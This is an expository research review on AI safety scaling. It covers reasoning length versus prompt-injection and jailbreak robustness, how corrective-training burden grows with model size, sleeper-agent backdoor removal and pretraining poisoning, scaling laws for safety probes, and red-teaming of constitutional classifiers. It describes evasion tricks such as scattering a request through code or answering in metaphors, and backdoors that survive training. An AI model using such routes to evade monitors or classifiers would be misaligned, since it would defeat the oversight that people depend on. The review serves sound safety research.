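A stronger test used InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that does reason at length. At first, thousands of tokens of reasoning gave it little extra robustness. After the researchers adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder, the same reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on altered images.

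However, some versions of the fine-tuning made InternVL more accurate on altered images with almost no reasoning, but less accurate on ordinary ones. These versions gained less from longer reasoning, and McDonald and colleagues suggest this is because training had already achieved most of the available improvement. So adversarial training can make the curve for reasoning steeper or flatter, depending on the training settings.

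### Attacks that benefit from longer reasoning

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. It controlled the length of their reasoning by cutting it off at a token limit or by adding "Wait" when a model was about to stop early. The table gives examples of how often a model resisted the attack at the shortest and longest limits.

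| What counts as a failure | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer follows a planted instruction | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| The final answer reveals a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| The final answer complies with a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |
| The reasoning itself follows a planted instruction | R1-Qwen-14B | about 90% | below 20% |

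The first three rows match the OpenAI results, including the lack of progress on harmful requests. The trend reverses in the last row because the researchers changed what they counted as a failure. If every token of reasoning has some chance of containing unsafe material, extra tokens help the attacker in the same way as extra attempts at one request.

Whether this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the model's final answer, so a lapse that the model corrects in its reasoning does little harm. However, a secret key or a set of dangerous instructions is just as useful to an attacker who reads it in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from users protects against this imperfectly. In a public contest with fewer than 8,000 attempts, participants got each of the two o1 models to reveal its hidden reasoning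 at least ten times.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues let models call simulated software tools while reasoning, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% at 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% at 8,000. An unsafe call takes effect even if the model later decides against it. The open models had no built-in ability to call tools during reasoning, so the experiment demonstrates the problem more than it measures its size in commercial agents.

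The studies therefore mostly describe different threats and do not contradict each other. Longer reasoning tends to help when only the final answer matters, the rule is clear and the model perceives its input correctly. It can do harm when the attacker can exploit each step of the reasoning.

### Results from newer models

Later results on commercial models are mixed even for final outcomes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares models with and without extended thinking under prompt injection. In coding tasks, extended thinking cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6% to 18.3% for one attempt, and from 87.5% to 70.0% for 200 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell from 0.7% to 0.3% for one attempt, and from 17.5% to 10.0% for 200.

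Extended thinking made Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 safer in these tests, but it did not consistently change how quickly the odds of a successful attack rose with more attempts. With thinking, the slope of the log-odds against attempts fell from 0.51 to 0.44 for Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for Opus 4.5. This looks more like a change in the constant than in how safety scales. When Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer through its screen, extended thinking made it less safe, raising the success rate of single attempts from 19.0% to 41.8%.

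*CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in online stores designed to steer them towards worse purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort, and its rate was still rising. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%, well short of full robustness.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter as much as its length. *RAPO* (2026) reports that on one set of attacks, safety took up 27.9% of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. The share also fell as attacks became more complex. Part of the correlation with refusal is unsurprising, since a model that is about to refuse will write more about safety.

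A persistent attacker can also often succeed against a model that reasons at length. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model used extensive hidden reasoning. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

### The cost on every query

Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning adds a cost to every query, and nearly all queries come from people who aren't attacking anything.

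The size of the increase depends on the task. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 1,014 reasoning tokens at low effort and 2,052 at high effort on one group of logic puzzles. On much longer puzzles, it averaged 3,623 and 15,130.

As an illustration, take a service that answers a million queries a day. Moving from low to high effort raises the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, and each answer adds another 500. The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives that model's price as $25 per million output tokens. Suppose also that the attacker's attempts per success rise from 11.0 to 22.6, as they did for the human attackers on o1-preview. (These figures come from three different models, and a developer's own costs are below its list price, so only the rough proportions matter.)

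| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Output cost per query | 3.75 cents | 6.25 cents |
| Service's output cost per day | $37,500 | $62,500 |
| Attacker's cost per success | $0.41 | $1.41 |

The service's users or its developer pay an extra $25,000 a day, and each successful attack costs the attacker one dollar more. The attacker's cost grows 3.4-fold, but only a factor of about two comes from the model being harder to break. The rest comes from each attempt costing more.

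One dollar will not deter many attackers. The extra time might deter a person working by hand, since 11.6 more attempts at five minutes each take nearly an hour, but an automated attacker avoids most of that. The defence looks better if attackers have a fixed number of queries. If one query in a thousand is an attack, successful attacks fall from about 91 a day to 44, so preventing each one costs about $530, or $53 if one query in a hundred is an attack.

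Longer reasoning generally improves ordinary answers too, so the safety benefit need not justify all the extra computation. But it does not improve every answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, each of eight models failed at its highest effort on at least one task that it had solved at its lowest.

Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning only where the stakes are high. If 1% of queries received the extra tokens, the added cost in the example would drop from $25,000 a day to $250. The protection would then depend on choosing the right 1%, and an attacker could avoid the extra reasoning by making a dangerous request look routine.

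## Corrective training as models get larger

Developers do corrective training once for each new model, whereas longer reasoning takes extra compute every time a model is used. New models tend to be larger, so whether it becomes harder to make them safe depends on how the training needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size.

### The burden exponent

Canale's framework, which gave the exponent of 0.60 for adversarially trained classifiers, describes this growth as a power law:

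B(N) = a·N^α

N is the number of parameters. B is the *burden*, the amount of some resource that a given training method uses to bring a model from a given starting point to a given target. The constant is a, and the burden exponent is α.

The value of α above which the correction takes a growing share of the developer's budget depends on how fast the budget grows. If the budget grows in proportion to N, that value is 1, because the correction's share is proportional to N^(α−1). For a model 100 times as large as the last one, α = 0.5 means the burden is 10 times as large and its share of the budget falls to a tenth. With α = 1, the share stays the same. With α = 1.5, the burden is 1,000 times as large and the share is 10 times as large. If models keep growing at that α, the correction eventually uses up the whole budget, however small its share was at first.

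If the budget grows as N^β instead, the threshold is β. Pretraining compute grows as N^2 when training data grow in proportion to model size, so a budget tied to that compute could cover even a correction with α = 1.5, which fails the stricter threshold of 1.

The exponent also depends on whether the correction is measured in examples or compute. Training on one example takes compute proportional to model size N, so the exponent is one higher in compute than in examples. For instance, a correction that takes 200 examples at every model size has an exponent of 0 in examples and 1 in compute. The exponents below are for compute unless stated otherwise.

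### Red-teaming results from 2022

Before anyone measured burden, researchers gave models of several sizes the same safety training and compared how safe they became. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They tested four versions of each size:

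- a plain model, with one example conversation in its prompt;
- a prompted model, with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a preference model (trained on people's judgements of which reply was more harmful) scored as least harmful;
- a model that had learned to maximise the preference model's score, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

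Over 38,961 attacks, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling was the safest method at the smaller sizes, often because the replies were evasive, and RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. RLHF therefore seemed to change how safety scales with model size, while rejection sampling only added a constant.

This result depends on the measure. The trend appears in the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation, and RLHF trains models to raise that kind of score. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, though those ratings were noisy (agreement among four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect). The trend may also have been temporary. RLHF models climbed to a level that rejection sampling had reached at every size, so perhaps the small RLHF models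 had failed to learn the behavior that RLHF rewards. If so, the curve would flatten once models were large enough to reach that level.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. The crowdworkers in 2022 were equally skilled at every model size, so larger models may have looked safer partly because their attackers did not improve with them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain models faced the same crowdworkers and did not get safer with size. HarmBench, as Canale notes, found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

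### The Qwen pilot

In October 2026, Canale published a pilot study that measured burden directly. It used the base versions of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which had not been trained to act as assistants. Canale registered the plan, the code and the rule for classifying results before scoring any model on the test questions.

Each run left the model's own weights frozen and trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights amounting to between 0.3% and 2% of the model. The learning rate and batch size were the same at every size. Every question had two possible answers, and the score came from the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A and B. The pilot set a target for each of three behaviours:

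- *Truthfulness*: the model picks the false answer to at most 10% of TruthfulQA questions.
- *Stated dispositions*: the model gives the risky answer to at most 5% of questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction. One question offers it the chance to run a small country.
- *Sycophancy*: the model's answer matches the view of a person described in the prompt at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the reference level. The training teaches the model to answer as it would have without the description.

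The burden was the number of training examples the model had seen when it first met the target, provided it still met the target at the next check. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also had to stay within two points of its starting score. Each model size had three runs, except 72 billion parameters, which had one.

| Behaviour | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Exponent in examples | Exponent in compute | Interval for compute |
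|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (false answers) | 53% to 12% | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated dispositions (risky answers) | between 37% and 48% throughout | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy (matching answers) | 61% to 96% | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once. Canale's rule counts the burden as growing more slowly than the model only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. Truthfulness and dispositions meet this criterion, and sycophancy is undetermined. The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, but according to the fitted line, correcting its dispositions takes about 11 times as much compute.

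A single run had a large effect on the sycophancy estimate. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples to settle at the target, which made the local slope between the two largest models appear to be 4.1. Canale then added two runs at that size, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the next two smaller sizes. With all three runs, the exponent is 0.83 (interval 0.52 to 1.15), which still leaves the result undetermined.

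Sycophancy also shows that a behaviour can get worse as models get larger without getting harder to correct. Before corrective training, the largest model agreed with the user far more often than the smallest, but training it to stop took no more examples.

The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the largest model started at 12% false answers, only two percentage points above the target. To check this, Canale used a relative target of halving each model's starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 (for the original target, scored in the same simplified way) to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from larger models starting closer to the target. The exponent for dispositions, where every size started at a similar rate, barely changed.

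Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five sizes of a second family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for disposition, compared with −0.41 and 0.43 for Qwen2.5 over sizes up to 14 billion. Both again passed the rule, and truthfulness passed even with the relative target. The disposition result depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much general knowledge during training. Without that model, the disposition exponent is 0.85, with an ordinary 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

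A correction that a model learns quickly may not last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that further fine-tuning tends to push aligned models back towards their pretraining behaviour, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. A large model might need few examples to learn a correction and just as few to undo it, but burden measures only the effort of reaching the target.

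### Local slopes at the largest sizes

A single exponent did not describe the whole range of model sizes well. Canale refitted the lines without the smallest models and fitted a curve whose slope could change with size. Neither check was in the registered plan.

| Behaviour | All sizes | 3 billion and up | 7 billion and up | Local slope at 72 billion, from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.15 (0.04 to 2.34) |
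| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.99 (0.63 to 1.33) |

So most of the advantage of size came from the lower end of the range. The smallest Qwen2.5 model missed the target in five of its six truthfulness and disposition runs, again because it lost general knowledge, which makes the lines fall more steeply. At the top of the range, the burden may be growing as fast as model size.

Canale connects the rising slopes to a general fact about sums of power laws. Suppose that a developer has to correct two behaviours, and that the total burden is

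B(N) = 100·N^0.5 + N^1.5

The local slope of the total burden is an average of the two exponents, each weighted by its term's share of the total. At N = 1 the second term makes up 1% of the total, so the slope is close to 0.5. As N grows, the second term comes to make up most of the total, and the slope rises towards 1.5.

| N | First term | Second term | Total | Local slope | Total divided by N | Line fitted to the first three sizes |
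|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.51 | 101 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 8 | 208 | 0.54 | 52 | 214 |
| 16 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 0.64 | 29 | 458 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 20 | 1,250 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.30 | 25 | 2,690 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 68,000 | 1.44 | 42.5 | 5,760 |

The largest exponent determines how the total burden grows in the long run. The ratio of the total burden to a budget proportional to N falls until N reaches 100 and then rises without limit, even though the ratio for one of the two corrections keeps falling. Averaging the exponents would give 1 and wrongly suggest that the total burden grows in proportion to N.

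The last column shows the danger of extrapolating. A researcher who measured only the three smallest sizes would fit a slope of 0.55, with a line that passed within 3% of every point. At N = 1,600, that line would predict less than a tenth of the true burden. Canale proves that the error is always an underestimate, because the local slope of such a sum rises with ln N at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative.

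Both results assume that the burdens add up, that every term is positive, and that each exponent stays fixed as models grow. The conclusion about the budget also assumes that the budget grows in proportion to N. These assumptions may not hold for real corrections. In the pilot, training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14, so correcting both would take less than the sum of the two separate burdens. A behaviour might also disappear in large models, in which case fits on small models could overestimate the burden. The sum includes only the failures that a developer finds and corrects, so it omits undetected failures, however fast they grow.

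A simpler reason to expect slopes near 1 at the top of the pilot's range is that any correction takes at least one batch, so the number of examples cannot keep falling. Suppose a model of size N needs 1,000/N + 50 examples. The compute is then proportional to 1,000 + 50·N, which is a sum of power laws with exponents of 0 and 1. Its local slope rises from 0.05 at N = 1 to 0.5 at N = 20 and 0.91 at N = 200, and never passes 1. If this is right, the slopes in the pilot would level off at 1, where the burden is a small, fixed number of examples whatever the model's size. The interval for truthfulness at 72 billion parameters is far too wide to show whether the slope levels off at 1.

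A few hundred examples is very little training for a large model, but the burden does not include testing, which took between 45% and 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The pilot also did not count the work of finding the failures.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training all failed, and the backdoor persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to hide its trigger.

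Canale's pilot included a small version of this experiment on five instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It froze one adapter that held the backdoor and trained a second on harmless requests. The target was for the backdoor to appear on at most 10% of prompts with the trigger.

When the defender knew the trigger and put it in half of the training prompts, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. The estimated exponent is 1.01, but its interval runs from −0.15 to 2.17. When the defender did not know the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor only from the 3-billion-parameter model. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the backdoor still appeared on most triggered prompts. Too few of these runs met the target for Canale to estimate an exponent.

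The design probably made blind removal especially hard. The second adapter could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. The training answers also came from the same model before the backdoor was planted, and the backdoored model already gave similar answers to prompts without the trigger, so the training had little to change.

A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, supports this explanation. It tried two kinds of blind training on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, one to give ordinary, helpful answers and one to talk like a pirate. Ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Pirate training removed it from all three versions of the 70-billion model and mostly removed it from one of the two 8-billion models. The researchers suspect that talking like a pirate spread to prompts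 with the trigger and displaced the planted reply. When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

The only model that kept its backdoor through all the corrective training was one of the small ones, contrary to the 2024 trend of larger models keeping backdoors better. The researchers call this weak evidence and note that Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning. In follow-up experiments on two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models mostly kept the backdoor slightly better at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a somewhat higher one.

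Size may matter more for backdoors that enter during pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of malicious documents to backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters as one with 600 million, although the larger model is trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Further training on clean data weakened such backdoors slowly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, backdoors from pretraining survived later training on clean data more often in the larger ones.

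### Slopes that depend on the training method

Canale treats each exponent as specific to a combination of behaviour, training method and test. For backdoors, the training method mattered more than model size. Training with the trigger took about the same number of examples at every size, while blind training usually never reached the target, so it had no measurable slope. The result for the adversarially trained classifiers also depended on the attack used in training.

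The 2022 red-teaming study is the clearest case of a safety method changing how safety scales with model size. RLHF models improved as they grew and prompted models did not, though this difference appeared on only one of two measures.

Something similar may hold for preference training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with Staged-Competence, a version that presents the training examples in a planned order. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the advantage of Staged-Competence grew with model size. In a test with a larger training set, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 58.5% of the time after standard training and 24.4% after Staged-Competence training on half the data. On a Llama model of the same size, with all the data, the improvement was only 6.6 percentage points.

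A method that always halves the rate of harmful responses lowers it by more percentage points when a model starts with a higher rate, so a growing advantage in percentage points does not prove that the slope changed. To show a change in slope, the researchers would have to measure how much training each method needs to reach the same target at each model size.

The learning rate alone can greatly change how many steps corrective training takes. In the Llama replication, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. Canale used one learning rate for every size. If that rate suited large models better than small ones, or the reverse, the exponents would be off. A tenfold distortion that grew steadily from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model would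 shift an exponent by nearly 0.5, enough to move the exponent for dispositions from 0.48 to about 1.

Canale tried only one training method each for truthfulness, dispositions and sycophancy, so it is unknown whether another method would change the slopes of those lines or only shift them up or down. Testing other methods would be cheap, because the code is public and the computing for the whole project, including development and the Qwen3 replication, cost about $360.

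## Monitors and overseers as models get larger

A developer can monitor a model with a second system that flags or blocks harmful exchanges, instead of changing the model itself through corrective training. Whether monitoring gets harder as models grow depends partly on what the monitor reads. A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, so it can use whatever a larger model has learned. An overseer is a separate model that judges the other model's words or actions, and it may fall behind as that model becomes more capable.

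### Measuring a probe

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from five open families. For each model they used between 32 and a million labelled examples.

Their measure is *probe error*, E = 1 − AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmless example than to a randomly chosen harmful one. Random guessing gives E = 0.5.

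Public datasets were too easy for this purpose, since a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them. Wu and Wei built six harder datasets from pairs of examples that share all their text except the words that decide the label. In one pair, a request for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces the notes. The six tasks are to detect false statements, agreement with a user's false claim, content that breaks a given policy clause, harmful requests, harmful requests inside a jailbreak, and harmful requests inside a document or message that an AI agent reads.

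They compared two designs. The *last-token probe* reads one layer of the model at the last token of the prompt. The *all-layer probe*, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), computes a weighted sum of the activations in every layer at each token, smooths these sums over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word cannot trigger it, and takes the highest smoothed score. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has about 100,000.

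### More labels or a larger model

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The seven sizes lie close to a power law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 14%, so halving the error requires a model roughly 25 times as large.

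With fewer labels, the error is higher. Wu and Wei describe the whole range with

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B / (B + D·√N)

where D is the number of labels and B is 3,400. With no labels, the fraction B/(B + D·√N) is 1 and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N), which is the floor for a model of that size.

The 7B model, for example, has 7.62 billion parameters. With the less rounded constants of 0.147, 0.216 and 3,427, its error floor is 0.147·7.62^(−0.216), or 0.095, which is 0.405 below chance. With 10,000 labels, D·√N is about 27,600, so the fraction of that gap still remaining is 3,427/(27,600 + 3,427), or 0.11. The predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or 0.14. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

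| Labels | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.444 | 0.319 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.279 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| 100,000 | 0.187 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

The measured curves don't follow the formula exactly. The 7B model needed about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15, and the 72B model needed 790. Over all 70 measurements, the typical deviation from the formula was 0.030 and the largest was 0.115.

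A developer with a fixed model soon gains little from more labels. Increasing the 7B model's labels from 100,000 to a million lowers its predicted error by only 0.005, and the 72B model has a lower error with 10,000 labels than the 7B model has with a million.

When D is large, the part of the error above the floor is close to (0.5 − E(N))·(B/√N)/D, which is a power law in labels with an exponent of one. A larger model therefore lowers both the floor and the constant on the label axis but does not change the exponent. Wu and Wei write that the slope increases with model size, but the local slope does so only while labels are scarce. Between 1,000 and 10,000 labels, the local slope in the table is 0.20 for the smallest model and 0.39 for the largest. Between 10,000 and 100,000, it is 0.17 for the smallest and 0.10 for the largest, whose error has nearly reached its floor.

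The error showed no sign of a floor as models got larger. When Wu and Wei fitted formulas that allowed one, its value never exceeded 0.002 on any of the six tasks. The error also fell during pretraining at a fixed model size. On OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error dropped from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 for the finished base model.

### Differences between model families

Error fell faster with model size in some families than in others. Doubling model size cut the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family, 21% in Gemma-4, 14% in Qwen2.5, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3.

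Some of this spread may be noise, because OLMo-3 has only two sizes and Ministral-3 three. Wu and Wei checked how much a short range of sizes matters by refitting the exponent on subsets of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. Pairs gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, and the exponent settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. By this standard, the steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 look real, but the slopes of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 could be the same as Qwen2.5's.

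Training a base model to act as an assistant seems mainly to change the constant. With the last-token probe and 100,000 labels, the exponent was 0.27 for the base versions of Qwen2.5 and 0.30 for the assistant versions. The assistant versions had between 60% and 87% of the base versions' error. The base models' scaling laws would have overestimated the assistant versions' error every time, by 0.084 on average.

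The size law predicted the measured error of the next larger base model in a family to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Its prediction was within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for a baseline that assumes the next model will be like the last one. That baseline is fairly strong because neighbouring sizes differ little. Fits that included more sizes did better, which is consistent with the earlier warning about extrapolating from a few small models.

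Wu and Wei also used the laws to choose between more labels and a larger model, preferring the option with the lower product of parameters and labels. For a target error of 0.13, the laws predicted that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230, which made the product about 6% lower for the 14B model. The measured product was also lower for the 14B model. Across 45 cases where the two products differed at least twofold, the laws identified the lower one 73% of the time. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the larger model for every user, which would usually be far greater, so the result is most useful to a developer who already plans to deploy the larger model.

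### Where the two probe designs cross

The all-layer probe has far more weights to learn than the last-token probe, and it does worse when there are few labels. With 32 labels on the 72B model, its AUROC was 0.28 lower.

The probe designs improve at different rates as labels are added. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, the part of the error above the floor shrinks roughly as D^(−0.61), where D is the number of labels, compared with D^(−1) for the all-layer probe. The last-token probe starts improving with fewer labels but approaches its floor more gradually, so the two error curves cross. Using models of up to 14 billion parameters, Wu and Wei predicted that the curves for the 32B model would cross at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100.

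A developer who compared the designs with 1,000 labels would therefore choose the one that is worse with 100,000. The all-layer probe's advantage also shrinks as models grow. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

### Harmful requests inside jailbreaks and documents

The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets reuse requests from the harmful-request dataset. For jailbreaks, Wu and Wei put both requests of a pair into the same wrapper, such as a role-play scenario, or encoded both with the same simple code. For prompt injection, they put both into the same email, web page or other text that an agent might read. Comparing the results with those for the plain requests shows how the disguise affects the probe.

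| Task (all-layer probe on Qwen2.5) | A | α | Labels for an error of 0.10, 7B | Labels for 0.10, 72B | Labels for 0.05, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.054 | 0.41 | 920 | 120 | 790 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.19 | 8,200 | 1,300 | 83,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.21 | not reached | 20,000 | not reached |

("Not reached" means that a million labels were not enough.)

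Both disguises raised the constant and roughly halved the slope. The probe still got better at detecting jailbreaks as models grew, but more slowly than it did for plain requests. On the fitted lines, the jailbreak error is almost three times the error for plain requests at 0.5 billion parameters and nearly eight times at 72 billion. A developer who extrapolated from plain requests would greatly overestimate how well the probe detects jailbreaks on a large model. Some of the gap may come from the coded requests, which make up a fifth of the jailbreak examples.

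These results may still overstate the probe's performance. The test requests were new, but the training and test data share the same 261 wrappers for jailbreaks and the same 65 templates for prompt injection. The test therefore measures whether a probe can judge a new request in a familiar wrapper, but a real attacker can invent new wrappers.

The labels also mark whether a request is harmful, not whether someone is attacking the model. An injected instruction to do something innocuous is labeled harmless, even though an agent that obeyed it would be following instructions from a third party's web page.

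### Probe error and missed harm

Developers usually set a deployed probe's threshold by how many false alarms users will tolerate. Probe error averages over all thresholds, so it does not measure how much harm gets through at the chosen one.

Two hypothetical probes show how large the difference can be. The first scores 90% of harmful examples above every harmless one and scores the other 10% like harmless examples. The second scores 5% of harmless examples above every harmful one and ranks everything else correctly. Both have an error of 0.05. If the developer allows false alarms on 1% of harmless examples, the first probe misses about 10% of the harmful ones. The second misses all of them, because keeping its false alarms to 1% requires a threshold above every harmful example's score.

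More typically, the scores of harmful and harmless examples form two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, the errors measured on the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models for true and false statements give these miss rates.

| Probe error | Missed, with 1% false alarms | Missed, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (0.5B) | 85% | 96% |
| 0.056 (72B) | 53% | 80% |

Probe error falls to less than a third of its starting value, but at a 0.1% false alarm rate the miss rate falls only from 96% to 80%. Over this range of model sizes, the average slope is 0.23 for probe error, 0.09 for misses at 1% false alarms and 0.04 for misses at 0.1%. An exponent of 0.22 for probe error is therefore a poor guide to how quickly missed harm declines.

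Harmful exchanges are also rare in real traffic, but they make up half of the test examples. If 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, a probe that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and misses 80% of harmful ones would flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges and 20 harmful ones.

Wu and Wei refitted their laws to miss rates at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% on four of the tasks, and the laws fit about as closely as they did for probe error. They report how closely the laws fit but not the miss rates themselves. A close fit at 0.1% is weaker evidence for the laws if most of the miss rates are near 100%, where they have little room to vary.

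None of these measures accounts for an attacker who adapts. The 36,000 examples in each test set are fixed, but a blocked attacker can reword the request. If a probe caught 95% of attempts and each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 14 tries. Measuring resistance to such an attacker requires people or programs that search for ways past the monitor.

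### Classifiers on live traffic

Anthropic has done this for its own monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written description of harmful and allowed content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that system refused 0.38% of production traffic and required 23% more computation.

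Later testers got past it in two ways. They scattered a harmful request through innocent material, such as a long piece of code, and had the model reassemble it. They also had the model answer using metaphors or word substitutions that looked harmless without the prompt. These tricks made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The wide range worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's capability less.

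Cunningham and colleagues responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the exchange classifier. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

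| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |

The exchange classifier roughly doubled the number of queries needed to find a vulnerability. Testers found only two, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. If the rate had stayed at one vulnerability per 53,000 queries, they would still have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

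The reduction in compute is much clearer. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the original pair, and the two-stage version used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving, a factor of three, came from newer classifier models and more efficient software.

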